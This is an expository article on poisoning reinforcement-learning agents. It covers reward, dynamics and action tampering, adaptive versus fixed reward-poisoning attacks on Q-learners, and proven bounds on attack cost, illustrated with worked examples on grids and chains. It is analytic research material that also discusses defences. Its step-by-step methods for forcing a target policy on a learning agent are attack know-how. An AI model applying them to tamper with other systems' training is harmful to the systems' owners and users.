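# Why poisoning strategies are hard to learn, and how the difficulty grows with the environment, the attacker's options and the target behaviour

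## How an attacker learns to poison a learning agent

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error which actions earn it the most reward. Because the agent learns from feedback, anyone who controls part of that feedback can influence what it learns. Poisoning means tampering with the training data, the rewards or the training environment so that the agent, now called the victim, learns behaviour the attacker wants. A poisoned agent keeps that behaviour after the attacker has gone, unlike a trained agent that is fooled by a misleading input.

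An attacker often has to learn how to poison a given victim. The victim changes as it trains, every intervention changes what it does next, and the attacker may have no formula for predicting the result. Some researchers have therefore let the attacker learn by trial and error too. Xu (2023) argued in the doctoral thesis *Environment Poisoning in Reinforcement Learning* that the attacker's task gets harder as the victim's environment becomes more sophisticated, the range of changes the attacker can make grows, and the target behaviour becomes more complex.

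### A robot at a river

The usual model of a reinforcement learning task is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each step, and the environment dynamics, meaning the probability of each next state after an action. A policy is a rule that gives the agent's action, or the probability of each action, in each state. The agent looks for the policy with the highest total reward, usually with a discount factor γ that makes later rewards count for less.

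As an example, a delivery robot starts on a river bank, with a depot on the far side. It receives a reward of −1 for every step until it arrives. It has three moves: taking the bridge, which reaches the depot in one step; taking the road, which reaches it in two; and waiting, which leaves the robot where it is. The robot has to discover that the best policy is to take the bridge.

Q-learning, one of the standard algorithms, does this with a table. For each state s and action a the table holds a number Q(s,a), an estimate of the total reward that follows if the agent takes that action now and behaves as well as it can afterwards. After each step the agent corrects one entry:

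Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a) ]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the new state, the maximum is over the actions a′ available there, and the learning rate α sets the size of the correction. If α = 0.1, γ = 1 and every entry in the table starts at zero, the robot's first crossing changes Q(bridge) to −0.1 and its second changes it to −0.19. After 22 crossings Q(bridge) is about −0.9, and it continues to approach −1. Q(road) approaches −2, and so does Q(wait), since waiting adds a step before the bridge. The robot mostly picks the action with the highest value, but sometimes picks a random one so that it keeps checking the alternatives. It never sees the dynamics, so it learns about the bridge only from r and s′.

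### Where the attacker can interfere

Suppose an attacker wants the robot to take the road when it is at the river bank. The river bank is then the target state, where the attacker cares what the victim does, and the road is the target policy's choice there. A conference tutorial, *Adversarial Sequential Decision Making* (2022), describes the training loop. The agent perceives a state and chooses an action, and the environment receives the action and returns a reward and the next state. An attacker can alter the action before it reaches the environment, or the reward and the perceived state before they reach the agent.

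Changing the rewards is the most direct way to poison the agent. If the attacker takes 1.5 off the reward for every crossing, Q(bridge) settles at −2.5 and the agent learns to prefer the road. The attacker needs access to the reward signal to do this. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2021) object in *Transferable Environment Poisoning* that attackers often lack this access, because some robots compute their rewards from built-in sensors that no outsider can reach.

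An attacker can change the environment's dynamics without tampering with the robot itself. For example, it could damage the bridge so that each attempt to cross succeeds only 40 per cent of the time and otherwise leaves the robot on the bank. Crossing then takes 2.5 attempts on average, while the road takes two steps. Every reward the robot receives is genuine, and it correctly concludes that the road is faster in the world it trained in. Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues (2020), in *Policy Teaching via Environment Poisoning*, studied changes to both rewards and dynamics by an attacker that also wants to stay inconspicuous.

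An attacker can also replace the actions the victim executes. When the robot commands "bridge", the attacker sends "wait" to the motors instead, so the robot stays on the bank and incurs the penalty for a step. The robot attributes this result to "bridge", and its estimate of that action's value falls towards −3. The attack requires a move worse than the target, the road, because no substitution can make the worst available move look good.

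The last handle is the behaviour of other agents around the victim. Brafman and Tennenholtz (1996), in *On Partially Controlled Multi-Agent Systems*, put a teacher and a learning student into a repeated game in which the student's pay depends on both their moves. The teacher wants the student to adopt action 1. Three of their payoff tables show how much turns on the numbers:

| Student's pay for action 1 (teacher plays I / II) | Student's pay for action 2 (teacher plays I / II) | How to teach action 1 |
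|---|---|---|
| 5 / 1 | 2 / 6 | Always play I |
| 3 / −2 | 5 / 6 | Impossible |
| 5 / −10 | 10 / −5 | Only by responding to the student |

In the middle game, action 2's lowest reward is higher than action 1's highest, so nothing the teacher does can help. The bottom game is a version of the prisoner's dilemma. Action 2's reward is 5 higher whichever move the teacher makes, so a teacher that always plays the same move fails. A teacher that rewards good choices and punishes poor ones may succeed. This is an adaptive attack, meaning that it responds to what the victim has learned so far. However, tit-for-tat, which copies the student's previous move, gave disappointing results, while a strategy computed from the student's Q-values worked very well on students whose choices had little randomness.

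### Teachers before attackers

That strategy can be computed because teaching is itself a Markov decision process (MDP), as Brafman and Tennenholtz noticed. Most later work on learned attacks shares this observation. The MDP's states are the student's possible Q-values, its actions are the teacher's moves, and its transitions follow from the student's update rule. If the teacher knows the student's Q-values, standard methods for solving MDPs yield the best teaching strategy.

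The number of states was also a problem. The simplest student kept two Q-values, one per action. Q-values are continuous, so the researchers divided each into roughly 200 levels, which gave about 40,000 states. A student that also remembers the last pair of moves is still tiny, but it needs eight Q-values. At the same resolution, that gives 200⁸, or about 2.6 × 10¹⁸, states.

Work on benevolent influence continued under the name of policy teaching. Zhang and Parkes (2008), in *Value-Based Policy Teaching with Active Indirect Elicitation*, considered an interested party that attaches extra rewards to states to change what an agent does, like a teacher with a limited supply of gold stars. Rabinovich, Dufton and colleagues (2010), in *Cultivating Desired Behaviour*, changed the environment's dynamics instead of the rewards. They give the example of a parent who fits safety wheels to a child's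 bicycle and gradually raises them. Demonstrations and promises of candy help little if the child keeps falling over, but the safety wheels let the child practise.

Their main experiment used a 4 by 4 grid of terrain in which each cell has a height and the slope affects how often a step succeeds. The learner's best route was the shortest one. The teacher diverted it to a path along the edges, and the learner settled on this detour in four rounds of its algorithm, as many as it had needed to find the shortest path unaided. The researchers' measure of the teacher's effort was 2.15 units for helping the learner towards its own best route and 7.17 for imposing the detour. This compares only two behaviours on one map, but it is an early sign that the choice of target affects how much effort the teacher needs.

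A teacher who can make a learner take a detour can also make it take a harmful one. Xu and colleagues call teaching and attacking mathematically equivalent. The same equations apply whether or not the learner benefits. Rakhsha and colleagues use both terms in their title.

### Two learners on two clocks

Xu and colleagues built their attack on the terrain grid and turned the teacher into a reinforcement learner. The result is a problem with two levels. At the lower level the victim learns to cross the terrain. At the upper level the attacker treats the victim, learning included, as its own environment. The upper level has the same parts as any other MDP:

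- The attacker's state is the victim's current policy together with the changes made to the environment so far.
- Its action is a further change, here to the heights of the cells. The set of all changes it can make at one step is the attacker's action space.
- Its transitions describe how the victim's policy shifts after training in the altered terrain. In the river example, this is the path from "damage the bridge" to "the robot now prefers the road".
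- Its cost combines how far the victim still is from the target policy with how far the terrain has moved from its natural shape.

The attacker learns an attack strategy, a rule that maps what it observes to the change it makes next. It looks for the strategy with the lowest total discounted cost.

The cost function comes from Rabinovich and colleagues and deserves a closer look, since a good deal hangs on it later. It compares two random processes over states and actions. One is what currently happens: the victim follows its present policy π in the altered dynamics T. The other is the attacker's ideal, in which the victim follows the target policy π* in the untouched dynamics T₀. For each step from (s,a) to (s′,a′) the measure takes the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities:

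log [ T(s′|s,a) π(a′|s′) / T₀(s′|s,a) π*(a′|s′) ] = log [ T / T₀ ] + log [ π / π* ]

It then averages over the steps that the victim takes in the long run. The right-hand side shows why one number can do two jobs, since the T term charges for tampering and the π term for disobedience. The cost is zero only if the victim does what the attacker wants in an environment that nobody has touched. (The logarithm blows up where π* gives an action no chance at all, so a computable version has to leave every action some small probability.)

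The attacker acts less often than the victim. Within one attacker step, which Xu and colleagues call an attack epoch, the terrain stays fixed while the victim trains for a set number of its own steps. The attacker then looks at the new policy and chooses again. It has to wait because the victim learns gradually. The river robot's entry for the bridge, for example, took 22 crossings to come within a tenth of its final value. An attacker that damaged the bridge and checked the policy one step later would learn almost nothing about whether the damage worked. Acting less often also means the attacker doesn't have to watch and edit every step, as reward-poisoning attacks that respond during training must do.

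The drawback is that each data point for the attacker requires a whole stretch of victim training. If an attacker needed 10,000 data points and each took 500 victim steps, it would have to run five million victim steps. It also has to start over many times, and in the training procedure that Xu and colleagues describe, each new attempt resets the terrain and the victim to their original condition. Because nobody can do that to a real victim, the attacker practises on a proxy agent whose learning algorithm and policy it knows in full (the white-box case). It then uses the strategy on victims whose algorithm and policy it may not know (the black-box case).

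### Xu's claim

In the closing chapter of the thesis, Xu raises the learning efficiency of the attack strategy as a concern and traces it to two sources. One is sample efficiency, because the deep reinforcement learning algorithms that train the attacker need many samples, and collecting each one takes the resources just described. Xu suggests learning a model of how the victim updates its policy, so that the attacker can train on the model's predictions.

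The other source of difficulty is environment complexity. Xu claims that the strategy becomes harder to learn when the victim's environment is more sophisticated, the attacker's action space is larger or the target behaviour is more complex. Xu proposes a curriculum in which the attacker first learns to enforce a small part of the target behaviour, then builds on that skill to enforce larger parts until it can enforce the whole.

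The claim appears among directions for future work, with no measurement there to support it, but an earlier chapter gives a reason. Xu writes that when the victim's world has more states, the attacker has more things it could change and must try more of them before it finds the effective ones. The target states are also further apart in a larger world, so the attacker probably has to change more of it to draw the victim through all of them. Counting cells supports this. A shortest path from corner to corner covers 7 of the 16 cells in a 4 by 4 grid and 19 of the 100 cells in a 10 by 10 grid, so the target path is longer in the larger grid but fills a smaller share of it, 19 per cent compared with 44.

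The same example shows a weakness in the claim as a scientific hypothesis, because enlarging the grid enlarges the environment, the attacker's action space and the target behaviour together. If an attacker then learns more slowly, it is unclear which of the three caused the slowdown. A clean test would hold the grid fixed and vary the number of cells the attacker can alter, or hold both the grid and that number fixed and lengthen the target path.

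"Sophisticated" is also imprecise. It can describe a larger map, but Xu also uses it for environments whose dynamics the attacker can hardly know, and these can be small. An attacker can handle a larger environment with more computing power, but needs to observe the victim's environment if its dynamics are unknown.

### What is reachable and what can be found

Xu's claim is about how much an attacker must search to find a strategy that works. This is a separate question from which behaviours the attacker's options can bring about at all. An attack is feasible if it can succeed within the limits set on the attacker, and if no feasible attack exists, no amount of learning will find one.

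It is fairly well understood which target policies an attacker can reach by changing rewards. *Adversarial Sequential Decision Making* shows how an attacker can make any target policy optimal if it can set rewards of any size, separately for each action in each state. If the attacker loses either freedom, some targets become unreachable. Rabinovich and colleagues give an example on a grid of four cells. The learner is in the lower left cell and its goal is next to it, in the lower right. The teacher wants it to go up, across the top and down instead. If the teacher can only attach rewards to cells, the rewards must rise along the detour, or the learner would stop on the way. The lower right cell then has the highest reward, so the learner steps directly into it. Changing the dynamics solves this problem because the teacher can disrupt that one direct step.

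Extra options never shrink the set of behaviours an attacker can produce, because the attacker can ignore them, but they can easily make the search longer. On the terrain grid, Rabinovich and colleagues let their teacher alter the dynamics freely. With 16 cells, five moves (including staying put) and 16 possible destinations, the dynamics form a table of 1,280 probabilities. An attacker who works through the heights of the cells has only 16 numbers to set. This leaves far less to search through, but rules out any behaviour that no terrain can produce.

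The difficulty of the search also depends on how the attacker states its goal. *Policy teaching through reward function learning* (Zhang, Parkes and Chen, 2009) shows that an attacker with one particular policy in mind, who knows the agent's rewards and can add to them, can find the smallest added rewards that work by solving a linear program, which computers do routinely even for very large problems. If the attacker would accept many policies and wants the most valuable one it can induce within a budget, the problem is NP-hard, as Zhang and Parkes proved. This means that a fast general method for it would also solve many other problems for which no fast method is known. Their proof encodes a packing problem in the MDP. At each of n points the agent takes an item or leaves it, and the reward needed to make it take one uses up budget equal to the item's weight, so the attacker faces 2ⁿ possible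 selections. The second version is harder because the goal is less specific, even though the environment and the agent are no more sophisticated, which fits poorly with the idea that difficulty depends on the complexity of the target behaviour.

An attack strategy that is easy to find may still be slow to take effect. *Adversarial Sequential Decision Making* contrasts fixed reward-poisoning attacks that can take time exponential in the number of states with an adaptive attack that needs only polynomial time.

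### Counting the choices on a grid

In a 4 by 4 terrain grid with four moves, the victim's policy takes 16 × 4 = 64 numbers and the terrain another 16, so an attacker that observes both reads 80 numbers and sets 16. The attacker's neural network in the experiments of Xu and colleagues has 80 inputs, 16 outputs and hidden layers of 400 and 300 units. They don't say what each input stands for, so matching the network to these counts is an inference, but a picture in Xu's thesis supports it by showing the terrain changes as a table of four rows and four columns.

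An n by n grid gives the attacker 5n² numbers to read and n² to set. Those figures grow moderately with n, but the number of combinations of settings grows much faster. If the attacker could only lower, leave or raise each cell, there would be 3^(n²) combinations.

| Grid | Numbers read | Numbers set | Joint choices with three settings per cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 by 4 | 80 | 16 | 3¹⁶, about 43 million |
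| 5 by 5 | 125 | 25 | 3²⁵, about 850 billion |
| 10 by 10 | 500 | 100 | 3¹⁰⁰, about 5 × 10⁴⁷ |

These are the choices for a single attacker step, and testing each one requires training the victim for a while. Trying them all would already take a lot of work on the 4 by 4 grid and would never be feasible on the 10 by 10 grid.

The attacker does not have to try most of the 43 million combinations of heights, because the cost function is smooth, or nearly so. Raising one cell slightly changes the dynamics slightly, and therefore the cost. The attacker can use this to find which direction lowers the cost for all 16 heights at once, and move them all a little that way. In the method that Xu and colleagues used for continuous heights, one network learns to predict the long-run cost of a change, and training adjusts the strategy network to lower that prediction. If the attacker's only feedback were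 "success" or "failure" at the end, it would have no direction to follow until it found a working terrain by luck.

The victim's policy can remove this smoothness. A robot that always picks its highest Q-value keeps using the bridge at 80 per cent reliability and at 60, then switches to the road when reliability drops below 50. Until then, the attacker sees no change in the robot's behaviour and can't tell whether it is making progress. Rabinovich and colleagues avoided this by giving their learner a soft-max policy, in which the probability of each action rises steadily with its value, so small changes in the dynamics also change the policy. In the river example, leaving waiting aside, a soft-max robot takes a perfectly reliable bridge 73 per cent of the time and an 80 per cent reliable one 68 per cent of the time, so the attacker can detect partial progress.

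The victims in the experiments of Xu and colleagues pick their best-valued move most of the time, so their policies change abruptly. The attacker's cost function still falls a little each time the victim adopts the target behaviour in one more cell. But these small steps can lead to a plateau where no small change of terrain helps, although a large one would. The attacker also has to estimate the slope from samples. There is more to estimate with 100 adjustable heights than with 16, and each sample requires a period of victim training.

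## Proofs about how long it takes to force a behaviour

An attacker that knows everything about its victim can still need a long time to change what the victim does. In *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2020) worked out how long it takes to force a policy on a Q-learner by changing its rewards. They found that adaptive attacks can do this in polynomial time, while non-adaptive attacks take exponential time. They designed these attacks by hand, so the proofs don't cover the search for a strategy, which is what Xu's claim is about. Slow attacks still lengthen that search when the attacker learns by trial and error, because each trial takes longer to run.

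### Counting the steps

After each of the victim's steps, the attacker adds an amount δ of its choice, between −Δ and Δ, to the reward. In this white-box setting, the attacker knows the environment and the learning algorithm, and it sees the victim's whole Q-table. Like the river robot, the victim sometimes picks an action at random. Under the ε-greedy rule it follows, this happens with probability ε, and the random pick can also be the best action.

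The attack cost is the expected number of steps on which the Q-table ranks a non-target action first in at least one target state. This measure is strict because if the attacker has forced the target action in only nine of ten target states, every step still adds to the cost, even when the victim is nowhere near the tenth. An attack is feasible if the total cost stays finite over an endless run, so the attacker has to establish the target policy and maintain it while the victim keeps learning.

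The running example is a chain of five states with the goal at the right end. Each move gives a reward of −0.1, reaching the goal gives a reward of 1, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. The left end has a wall, so a victim that moves left there stays where it is. The best policy is to go right in every state. The attacker wants the victim to go left into the wall in the leftmost state and right in all the others.

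### How far the attacker can push the victim's values

If the attacker adds Δ to every reward for ever, the value of every action rises by Δ + γΔ + γ²Δ + … = Δ/(1 − γ), which is 10Δ when γ = 0.9. If the attacker can change each reward by at most Δ, no pattern of changes can raise or lower a value by more than this in the long run.

To prove this, Zhang and colleagues imagine two more learners that pass through the same states and actions as the victim. One always receives Δ more than the true reward, and the other always receives Δ less. A higher reward or a higher value for the next state can only raise an updated Q-value, so the victim's Q-values always stay between theirs. Because the two learners have consistent rewards, the standard convergence theorem for Q-learning applies to them, and their Q-values settle at the true values plus and minus Δ/(1 − γ). The victim's Q-values may never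 settle, but they end up between these limits. The theorem requires that the victim keeps trying every action in every state and that its learning rate shrinks over time, neither too fast nor too slowly.

A large gap between the best and second-best actions protects the victim for this reason. At most, the attacker can push the best action down by Δ/(1 − γ) and its rival up by as much, which closes a gap of 2Δ/(1 − γ). A gap g is therefore safe as long as Δ is below (1 − γ)g/2. This gives two thresholds:

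- Δ₁ uses the smallest gap between best and second-best actions anywhere in the environment. Below it, the victim eventually learns the correct policy despite the attack.
- Δ₂ uses the largest gap that the attacker has to overcome for its particular target. Below it, the attacker can't keep the target policy in place, though it may still stop the victim from settling on the correct one.

On the chain, both thresholds come from the state by the wall. From there, the goal is four moves away, and going right is worth −0.1 − 0.09 − 0.081 + 0.656 = 0.385. Bumping into the wall once and then going right is worth −0.1 + 0.9 × 0.385 = 0.247. The difference is 0.1385, and multiplying it by (1 − γ)/2 = 0.05 gives 0.0069.

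Zhang and colleagues therefore suggest defending against poisoning by designing rewards so that good and bad actions differ widely in value. Multiplying every reward by ten would widen the gap, but this helps only if the attacker's limit doesn't grow with the rewards.

### An attack that never looks at the victim

The third threshold, Δ₃, comes from an attack that Zhang and colleagues construct. The attacker chooses the Q-table it wants the victim to have. In each target state, it raises the true values of the target actions by Δ/(1 + γ) and lowers those of all other actions by the same amount. It works out which rewards would make this table correct. The reward for an action changes by at most the change in the action's own value plus γ times the change in the value of the next state. The total is at most (1 + γ) × Δ/(1 + γ) = Δ, so the attack always stays within its limit.

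This closes a gap of 2Δ/(1 + γ), so it works if Δ exceeds (1 + γ)/2 times the largest gap. On the chain, this threshold is 0.95 × 0.1385 = 0.132. The target action's winning margin is then 2(Δ − Δ₃)/(1 + γ). *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, 2026) recovers this expression as a special case of a broader theory, but it measures the total amount by which the attacker changes rewards, so its result does not show how many steps an attack takes.

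In this non-adaptive attack, the attacker fixes a reward change for each state and action in advance and never consults the Q-table again. The victim is then an ordinary Q-learner in an environment with different rewards, so existing results on the speed of Q-learning apply directly.

The theory leaves open whether an attack can succeed when Δ is between Δ₂ and Δ₃, which differ by a factor of 19 at γ = 0.9. Simulations suggest that attacks can succeed in part of this range. With Δ = 0.1 on the chain, which is below Δ₃, Zhang and colleagues still found attacks that kept the target policy in place for most of a 100,000-step run.

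### Covering time

A Q-learner can't correct its estimate of an action it hasn't tried. How fast it learns therefore depends on the covering time L, roughly the number of steps it needs to try every action in every state, wherever it starts.

L can be enormous. Consider a victim on the chain that already goes right by preference, starting each episode next to the goal. With ε = 0.1 it explores on a tenth of its steps, and half of those random choices are "left", so it moves left 5 per cent of the time. It needs 20 steps on average to get one state to the left. Getting one state further takes another 400, because it usually drifts back and has to start again, and the third move left takes 7,620 more. Reaching the wall takes 8,040 steps in all. Each additional state multiplies the wait by about 19, and on a chain of 12 states it would be around seven trillion steps. (These figures come from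 solving the recursion that Zhang and colleagues set up. The closed formula they print does not solve it, though it grows at the same rate.)

Zhang and colleagues link L to learning speed using a result from Even-Dar and Mansour's *Learning Rates for Q-learning* (2003). If the learning rate falls as 1/t^ω, the time to reach a given accuracy grows at most like L^(3+1/ω) + L^(1/(1−ω)). Zhang and colleagues take ω close to ½ for convenience and conclude that their non-adaptive attack takes at most on the order of L⁵ steps. Since L can grow exponentially with the number of states, so can this bound.

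The fifth power of L is far too pessimistic. Setting ω to about 0.77 already lowers the exponent to roughly 4.3. *Sample Complexity of Asynchronous Q-Learning* (2020) makes the dependence on L linear for a constant learning rate. The bound is still exponential on the chain, because L is exponential there.

### Leading the victim by the nose

The Fast Adaptive Attack uses what the attacker sees in the Q-table. Its basic step is to change an action's ranking in a single update. If the victim has just taken the action the attacker wants, the attacker rewards it enough to rank that action first. Otherwise, the attacker punishes it enough to rank the chosen action below the desired one.

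Such changes can be large. Suppose the river robot from the previous section has settled on values of −1 for the bridge and −2 for the road, with a learning rate of 0.1. A fixed deduction of 1.5 per crossing makes the bridge look worse than the road after 11 crossings. To do this in one crossing, the attacker must deduct more than 10, because a single update lowers the bridge's value by only a tenth of the deduction.

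Being able to correct the victim's action in a state quickly doesn't help if the victim never visits that state. On the chain, an attacker that rewards only the target policy teaches the victim to go right, away from the wall, so a victim that never explores would never reach the wall. The Fast Adaptive Attack therefore gives the victim a temporary policy to follow. The attacker first makes "left" look best in every state, so the victim walks to the wall, and then teaches it to keep bumping into the wall. Next, the attacker changes the temporary policy so that it leads to the next target state, and teaches the victim to go right from that state.

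The order of the target states matters because the attack never undoes what it has taught the victim in a finished one. If the attacker first taught the victim to move right in the state next to the wall, it would block its own route to the wall. It therefore starts with the target state farthest from the victim's starting point and works back. Each finished state is then farther from the starting point than any remaining target state, so it is not on the shortest route to any of them.

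### The cost of another target state

Theorem 5 bounds the cost of the attack. Let k be the number of target states, |S| and |A| the numbers of states and actions, and H the maximum length of an episode. The ε-diameter D is the expected number of steps between the two states that are hardest to get between, for a victim that follows the best route but sometimes explores. The cost is then at most

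k |S| |A| H / (1 − ε) + [ |A| / (1 − ε) ] × ( |A| / ε )ᵏ × D

The first term covers the episodes in which the victim still has something to learn about the current route, and the second covers the travelling. With two actions and ε = 0.1, the travelling term is about 44D for one target state, 889D for two and 17,778D for three, so each additional target state multiplies it by 20.

The 20 comes from blocked routes. If the victim has learned to go right in a state where its route leads left, it gets through only if it happens to pick "left" while exploring, which has a chance of ε/|A| = 1/20 on each visit. The proof allows for such a block at every finished target state. Farthest-first order is meant to prevent these blocks, but the proof doesn't rely on it and holds for any order, as Zhang and colleagues point out. Because the proof allows for blocks, the bound goes to infinity as ε approaches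 zero, even though a victim that never explores is easy to lead along a clear route.

Getting a polynomial result from this requires three conditions. First, the number of target states, k, must be at most on the order of log |S|. If k equals the natural logarithm of |S|, for example, 20ᵏ is about |S|³, which allows four or five target states on a grid of 100 cells. Second, D must be polynomial. This holds on grids, where even a victim wandering at random reaches any cell within O(|S|²) steps. Third, Δ must be large enough that the limit never constrains the attacker. This condition defines the fourth threshold, Δ₄, which has no formula. For the chain, the researchers found it by simulation.

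| Limit on one reward change | Value on the chain | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Below Δ₁ | 0.0069 | The victim learns the correct policy |
| Below Δ₂ | 0.0069 | The attacker can't keep the target policy in place |
| Above Δ₃ | 0.132 | A fixed change to the rewards succeeds eventually |
| Above Δ₄ | 1 | The Fast Adaptive Attack works without hindrance |

The chain doesn't meet the condition on target states. The attacker has a preference in all four states before the goal, and a longer chain has more such states, so k grows at the same rate as |S|. For k = 4, the travelling term is about 356,000D. In 1,000 simulated runs with Δ = 1, the attack took 30.4 steps on average. On longer chains, Zhang and colleagues found that the number of steps grew only linearly, and they concluded that the bound could probably be improved.

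Their non-adaptive attack took 9,430 steps on the same chain, about 300 times as many. That is close to the 8,040 steps a right-going victim needs to reach the wall, which fits the covering-time explanation. But the non-adaptive attacker had a limit of only 0.2, so the comparison mixes the effects of adapting and of making larger changes. Other runs help to separate the two. Raising the limit to 1 improved non-adaptive attacks only slightly, including the best one a learning attacker could find. Lowering it to 0.1 removed the adaptive attacks' advantage. An attacker therefore gains from watching the Q-table only if it can make large enough changes in response. All these runs used a constant learning rate of 0.9, which the theorems on the first three thresholds do not allow, so they illustrate the theory but do not strictly test it.

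### Do non-adaptive attacks have to be slow?

The proofs don't establish the abstract's claim that non-adaptive attacks "require exponential steps". Theorem 4 gives an upper bound on the number of steps for one particular non-adaptive attack, and an upper bound can't show that an attack is slow. Proving the claim would require showing that every fixed rule for changing rewards takes exponentially long on some family of environments where an adaptive attack does not.

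The calculation for the chain comes closer, because the covering time there is exponential. But L has to hold throughout training, including after the victim has settled on the target policy, whereas the attacker needs the victim to see every state early on, before it settles on a policy. The victim can therefore learn about the wall quickly even if it is slow to revisit it later.

Zhang and colleagues also cite an example from *Is Q-learning Provably Efficient?* (2018), called the combination lock. The learner has to choose the right action many times in a row, and a single mistake puts the reward out of reach. Until it succeeds, every reward is zero and it learns nothing. With two actions and 20 correct choices needed, its chance of success is about one in a million per attempt. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) uses a version whose number of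 states grows with the length of the combination, so the wait also grows exponentially with the number of states. The lock shows that ε-greedy learning can take impractically long without help. An attacker could help without adapting, by attaching a fixed reward to each correct choice.

A fixed penalty for moving can have a similar effect. Koenig and Simmons (1993), in *Exploration with and without a Map*, considered a Q-learner that starts with a table of zeros, receives a penalty of 1 for every move and always takes the action with the highest value. Trying an action lowers its value, so the learner turns to actions it hasn't tried yet. In a deterministic world of n states, each reachable from every other, it finds a goal within O(n³) moves. Earlier work had concluded that such learners took exponential time to explore unless the algorithm was augmented. Koenig and Simmons (1996), in *The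 Effect of Representation and Knowledge on Goal-Directed Exploration with Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms*, proved that penalising moves, or choosing different starting values, was enough to avoid this.

An attacker could impose such a charge without ever seeing the Q-table, but it is less clear whether it could also get the victim to learn the target policy. A fixed rule has to lure the victim and teach it with the same rewards. On the chain, this means drawing the victim left towards the wall while teaching it that going right is better in every state along the way. The adaptive attacker avoids this conflict by changing its rewards over time. This is a good reason to expect non-adaptive attacks to be slower on the chain. The learned ones in the experiments did slow down roughly exponentially as the chain got longer, but this doesn't prove that all non-adaptive attacks must.

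Later convergence results leave the gap open. *A Minimal-Assumption Analysis of Q-Learning with Time-Varying Policies* (Nanda and Chen, 2025) derives a rate for learners whose exploration changes as they learn, as this victim's does. This rate gives an upper bound on how long the victim takes under a fixed attack, but again no lower bound. *Reward Poisoning in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) words the original finding more carefully than the original paper's abstract does, saying that adaptive attacks "can be exponentially faster".

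Adapting gives an attacker a much smaller advantage when it cannot lead the victim to other states. *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks* (2025) includes tests on bandits, tasks with a single state and a choice of actions. The tests measured regret, the reward a victim loses by not always choosing the best action. In one setting, a victim trained to withstand non-adaptive attacks had a regret of 14.1 against a non-adaptive attacker and 44.6 against an adaptive one. A victim trained against adaptive attackers had regrets of 19.6 and 21.5, respectively.

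### When even the best attack is slow

A follow-up by the same four researchers and a fifth does contain a lower bound, which also applies to adaptive attacks. In *The Sample Complexity of Teaching-by-Reinforcement on Q-Learning*, Zhang, Bharti and colleagues (2020) studied how many steps the best possible teacher needs in the worst case. Their teacher sees the Q-table and can set rewards of any size, and they varied what else the teacher controls.

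| What the teacher controls besides rewards | Steps needed in the worst case |
|---|---|
| The victim's actions, and any next state | S |
| Any next state | S(A − 1) |
| The next state, among those the dynamics allow | Order of SAH × (1/(1 − ε))ᵈ |
| Nothing | Order of SAH × (1/(p(1 − ε)))ᵈ |

S and A are the numbers of states and actions, d is the number of moves on the shortest route to the hardest-to-reach state, and p is the smallest non-zero probability in the environment dynamics. In this paper, ε is the chance that the victim departs from its best-valued action. The last row describes an adaptive attacker that, like the one in the earlier paper, can change only rewards, but has no limit on its changes.

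The worst case for that attacker is a long corridor that branches at the end into many states, and the attacker has to teach the victim what to do in each of them. Each move along the corridor succeeds with probability at most p, and any failure or stray move leaves the victim in a dead end until the episode ends. The victim therefore has one attempt per episode, which gets through all d moves with probability (p(1 − ε))ᵈ. The attacker can make the right moves as attractive as it likes, but it can't raise their probability of success above p.

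This lower bound holds for the best reward-changing attack, so it also holds for non-adaptive ones. In some environments, then, non-adaptive attacks require exponentially many steps, as claimed in the earlier paper's abstract, but adaptive attacks do too. The earlier polynomial result does not contradict this, because it applies to grids, where a victim that missteps loses a few moves rather than an episode. The corridor has an exponentially large ε-diameter.

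The follow-up also changes the picture for complex target behaviours. Its attack draws a tree of shortest routes from the starting state and teaches the far ends of the branches first, reusing each stretch of route for all the states beyond it. Because the proof takes advantage of this order, the number of steps grows only in proportion to the number of states, even if the attacker wants to dictate the action in every one of them. On the five-state chain, the bound comes to about ten episodes. The factor of 20 per target state therefore belongs to one method of proof and is poor evidence that attacks slow down so sharply as the target behaviour becomes more complex. (The two papers count slightly differently, since in the follow-up training stops as soon as the victim has learned the target policy.)

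For the environment, the bounds support a more specific version of Xu's claim: difficulty grows a great deal with long routes and unreliable moves, but little with size alone. On a 10 by 10 grid, the far corner is 18 moves away. If moves always work and the victim strays a tenth of the time, the exponential factor is only 6.7. If the smallest probability in the dynamics is one half, the factor rises to about 1.7 million on the same grid. That figure is a worst-case bound, and the actual factor would be far lower on an ordinary grid, where a slip doesn't end the attempt.

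In the table of teachers, each extra power reduces the number of steps that the best attack needs, from exponentially many down to one per state. So if a larger action space, Xu's second factor, makes an attack harder to learn, the difficulty must lie in finding the right strategy among the options. Zhang, Bharti and colleagues found some of this difficulty for a teacher that can choose among the next states the dynamics allow. Working out the fastest plan for a particular victim is then NP-hard, because the problem includes a version of the travelling salesman problem.

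## Proofs about which attacks exist and what it costs to find them

The bounds on attack time assume that the attacker has a strategy that works. Whether one exists, and how much computing or observation it takes to find, depends heavily on what the attacker can change. An attacker that can set rewards freely always has an attack and can quickly compute the one that changes the rewards least, while an attacker that can act only through another agent may be unable to work out whether any attack exists.

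### Rewards without limits

Rakhsha and colleagues considered a white-box attacker that knows the environment and wants its target policy to earn more per step than every other policy, by a margin ε. (From here on, ε means this margin, not the victim's exploration rate.) They proved that the attacker only has to make the target beat its neighbours by ε, where a neighbour is a policy that differs from the target in a single state. On a 10 by 10 grid with four moves, there are 4¹⁰⁰ policies, or about 1.6 × 10⁶⁰, but the target has only 300 neighbours. The proof assumes that the victim keeps returning to every state whatever policy it follows.

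A policy's average reward is the sum, over all states, of the share of time it spends in a state times the reward it gets there. If the attacker changes only rewards, these shares stay fixed. Each of the 300 conditions is then linear in the rewards, and standard software finds the smallest change that meets them all. A solution always exists because the attacker can lower the rewards for other actions as far as it likes. If it leaves the target's own rewards alone, the deduction it needs for an action in state s is

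(neighbour's average reward − target's average reward + ε) / neighbour's share of time in s

or nothing if this is negative. Suppose the neighbour earns 0.1 more per step than the target, ε is 0.1 and the neighbour spends 5 per cent of its time in s. The deduction is then 0.2/0.05 = 4. It has to be this large because the victim pays it on only one step in twenty.

### Changing where actions lead

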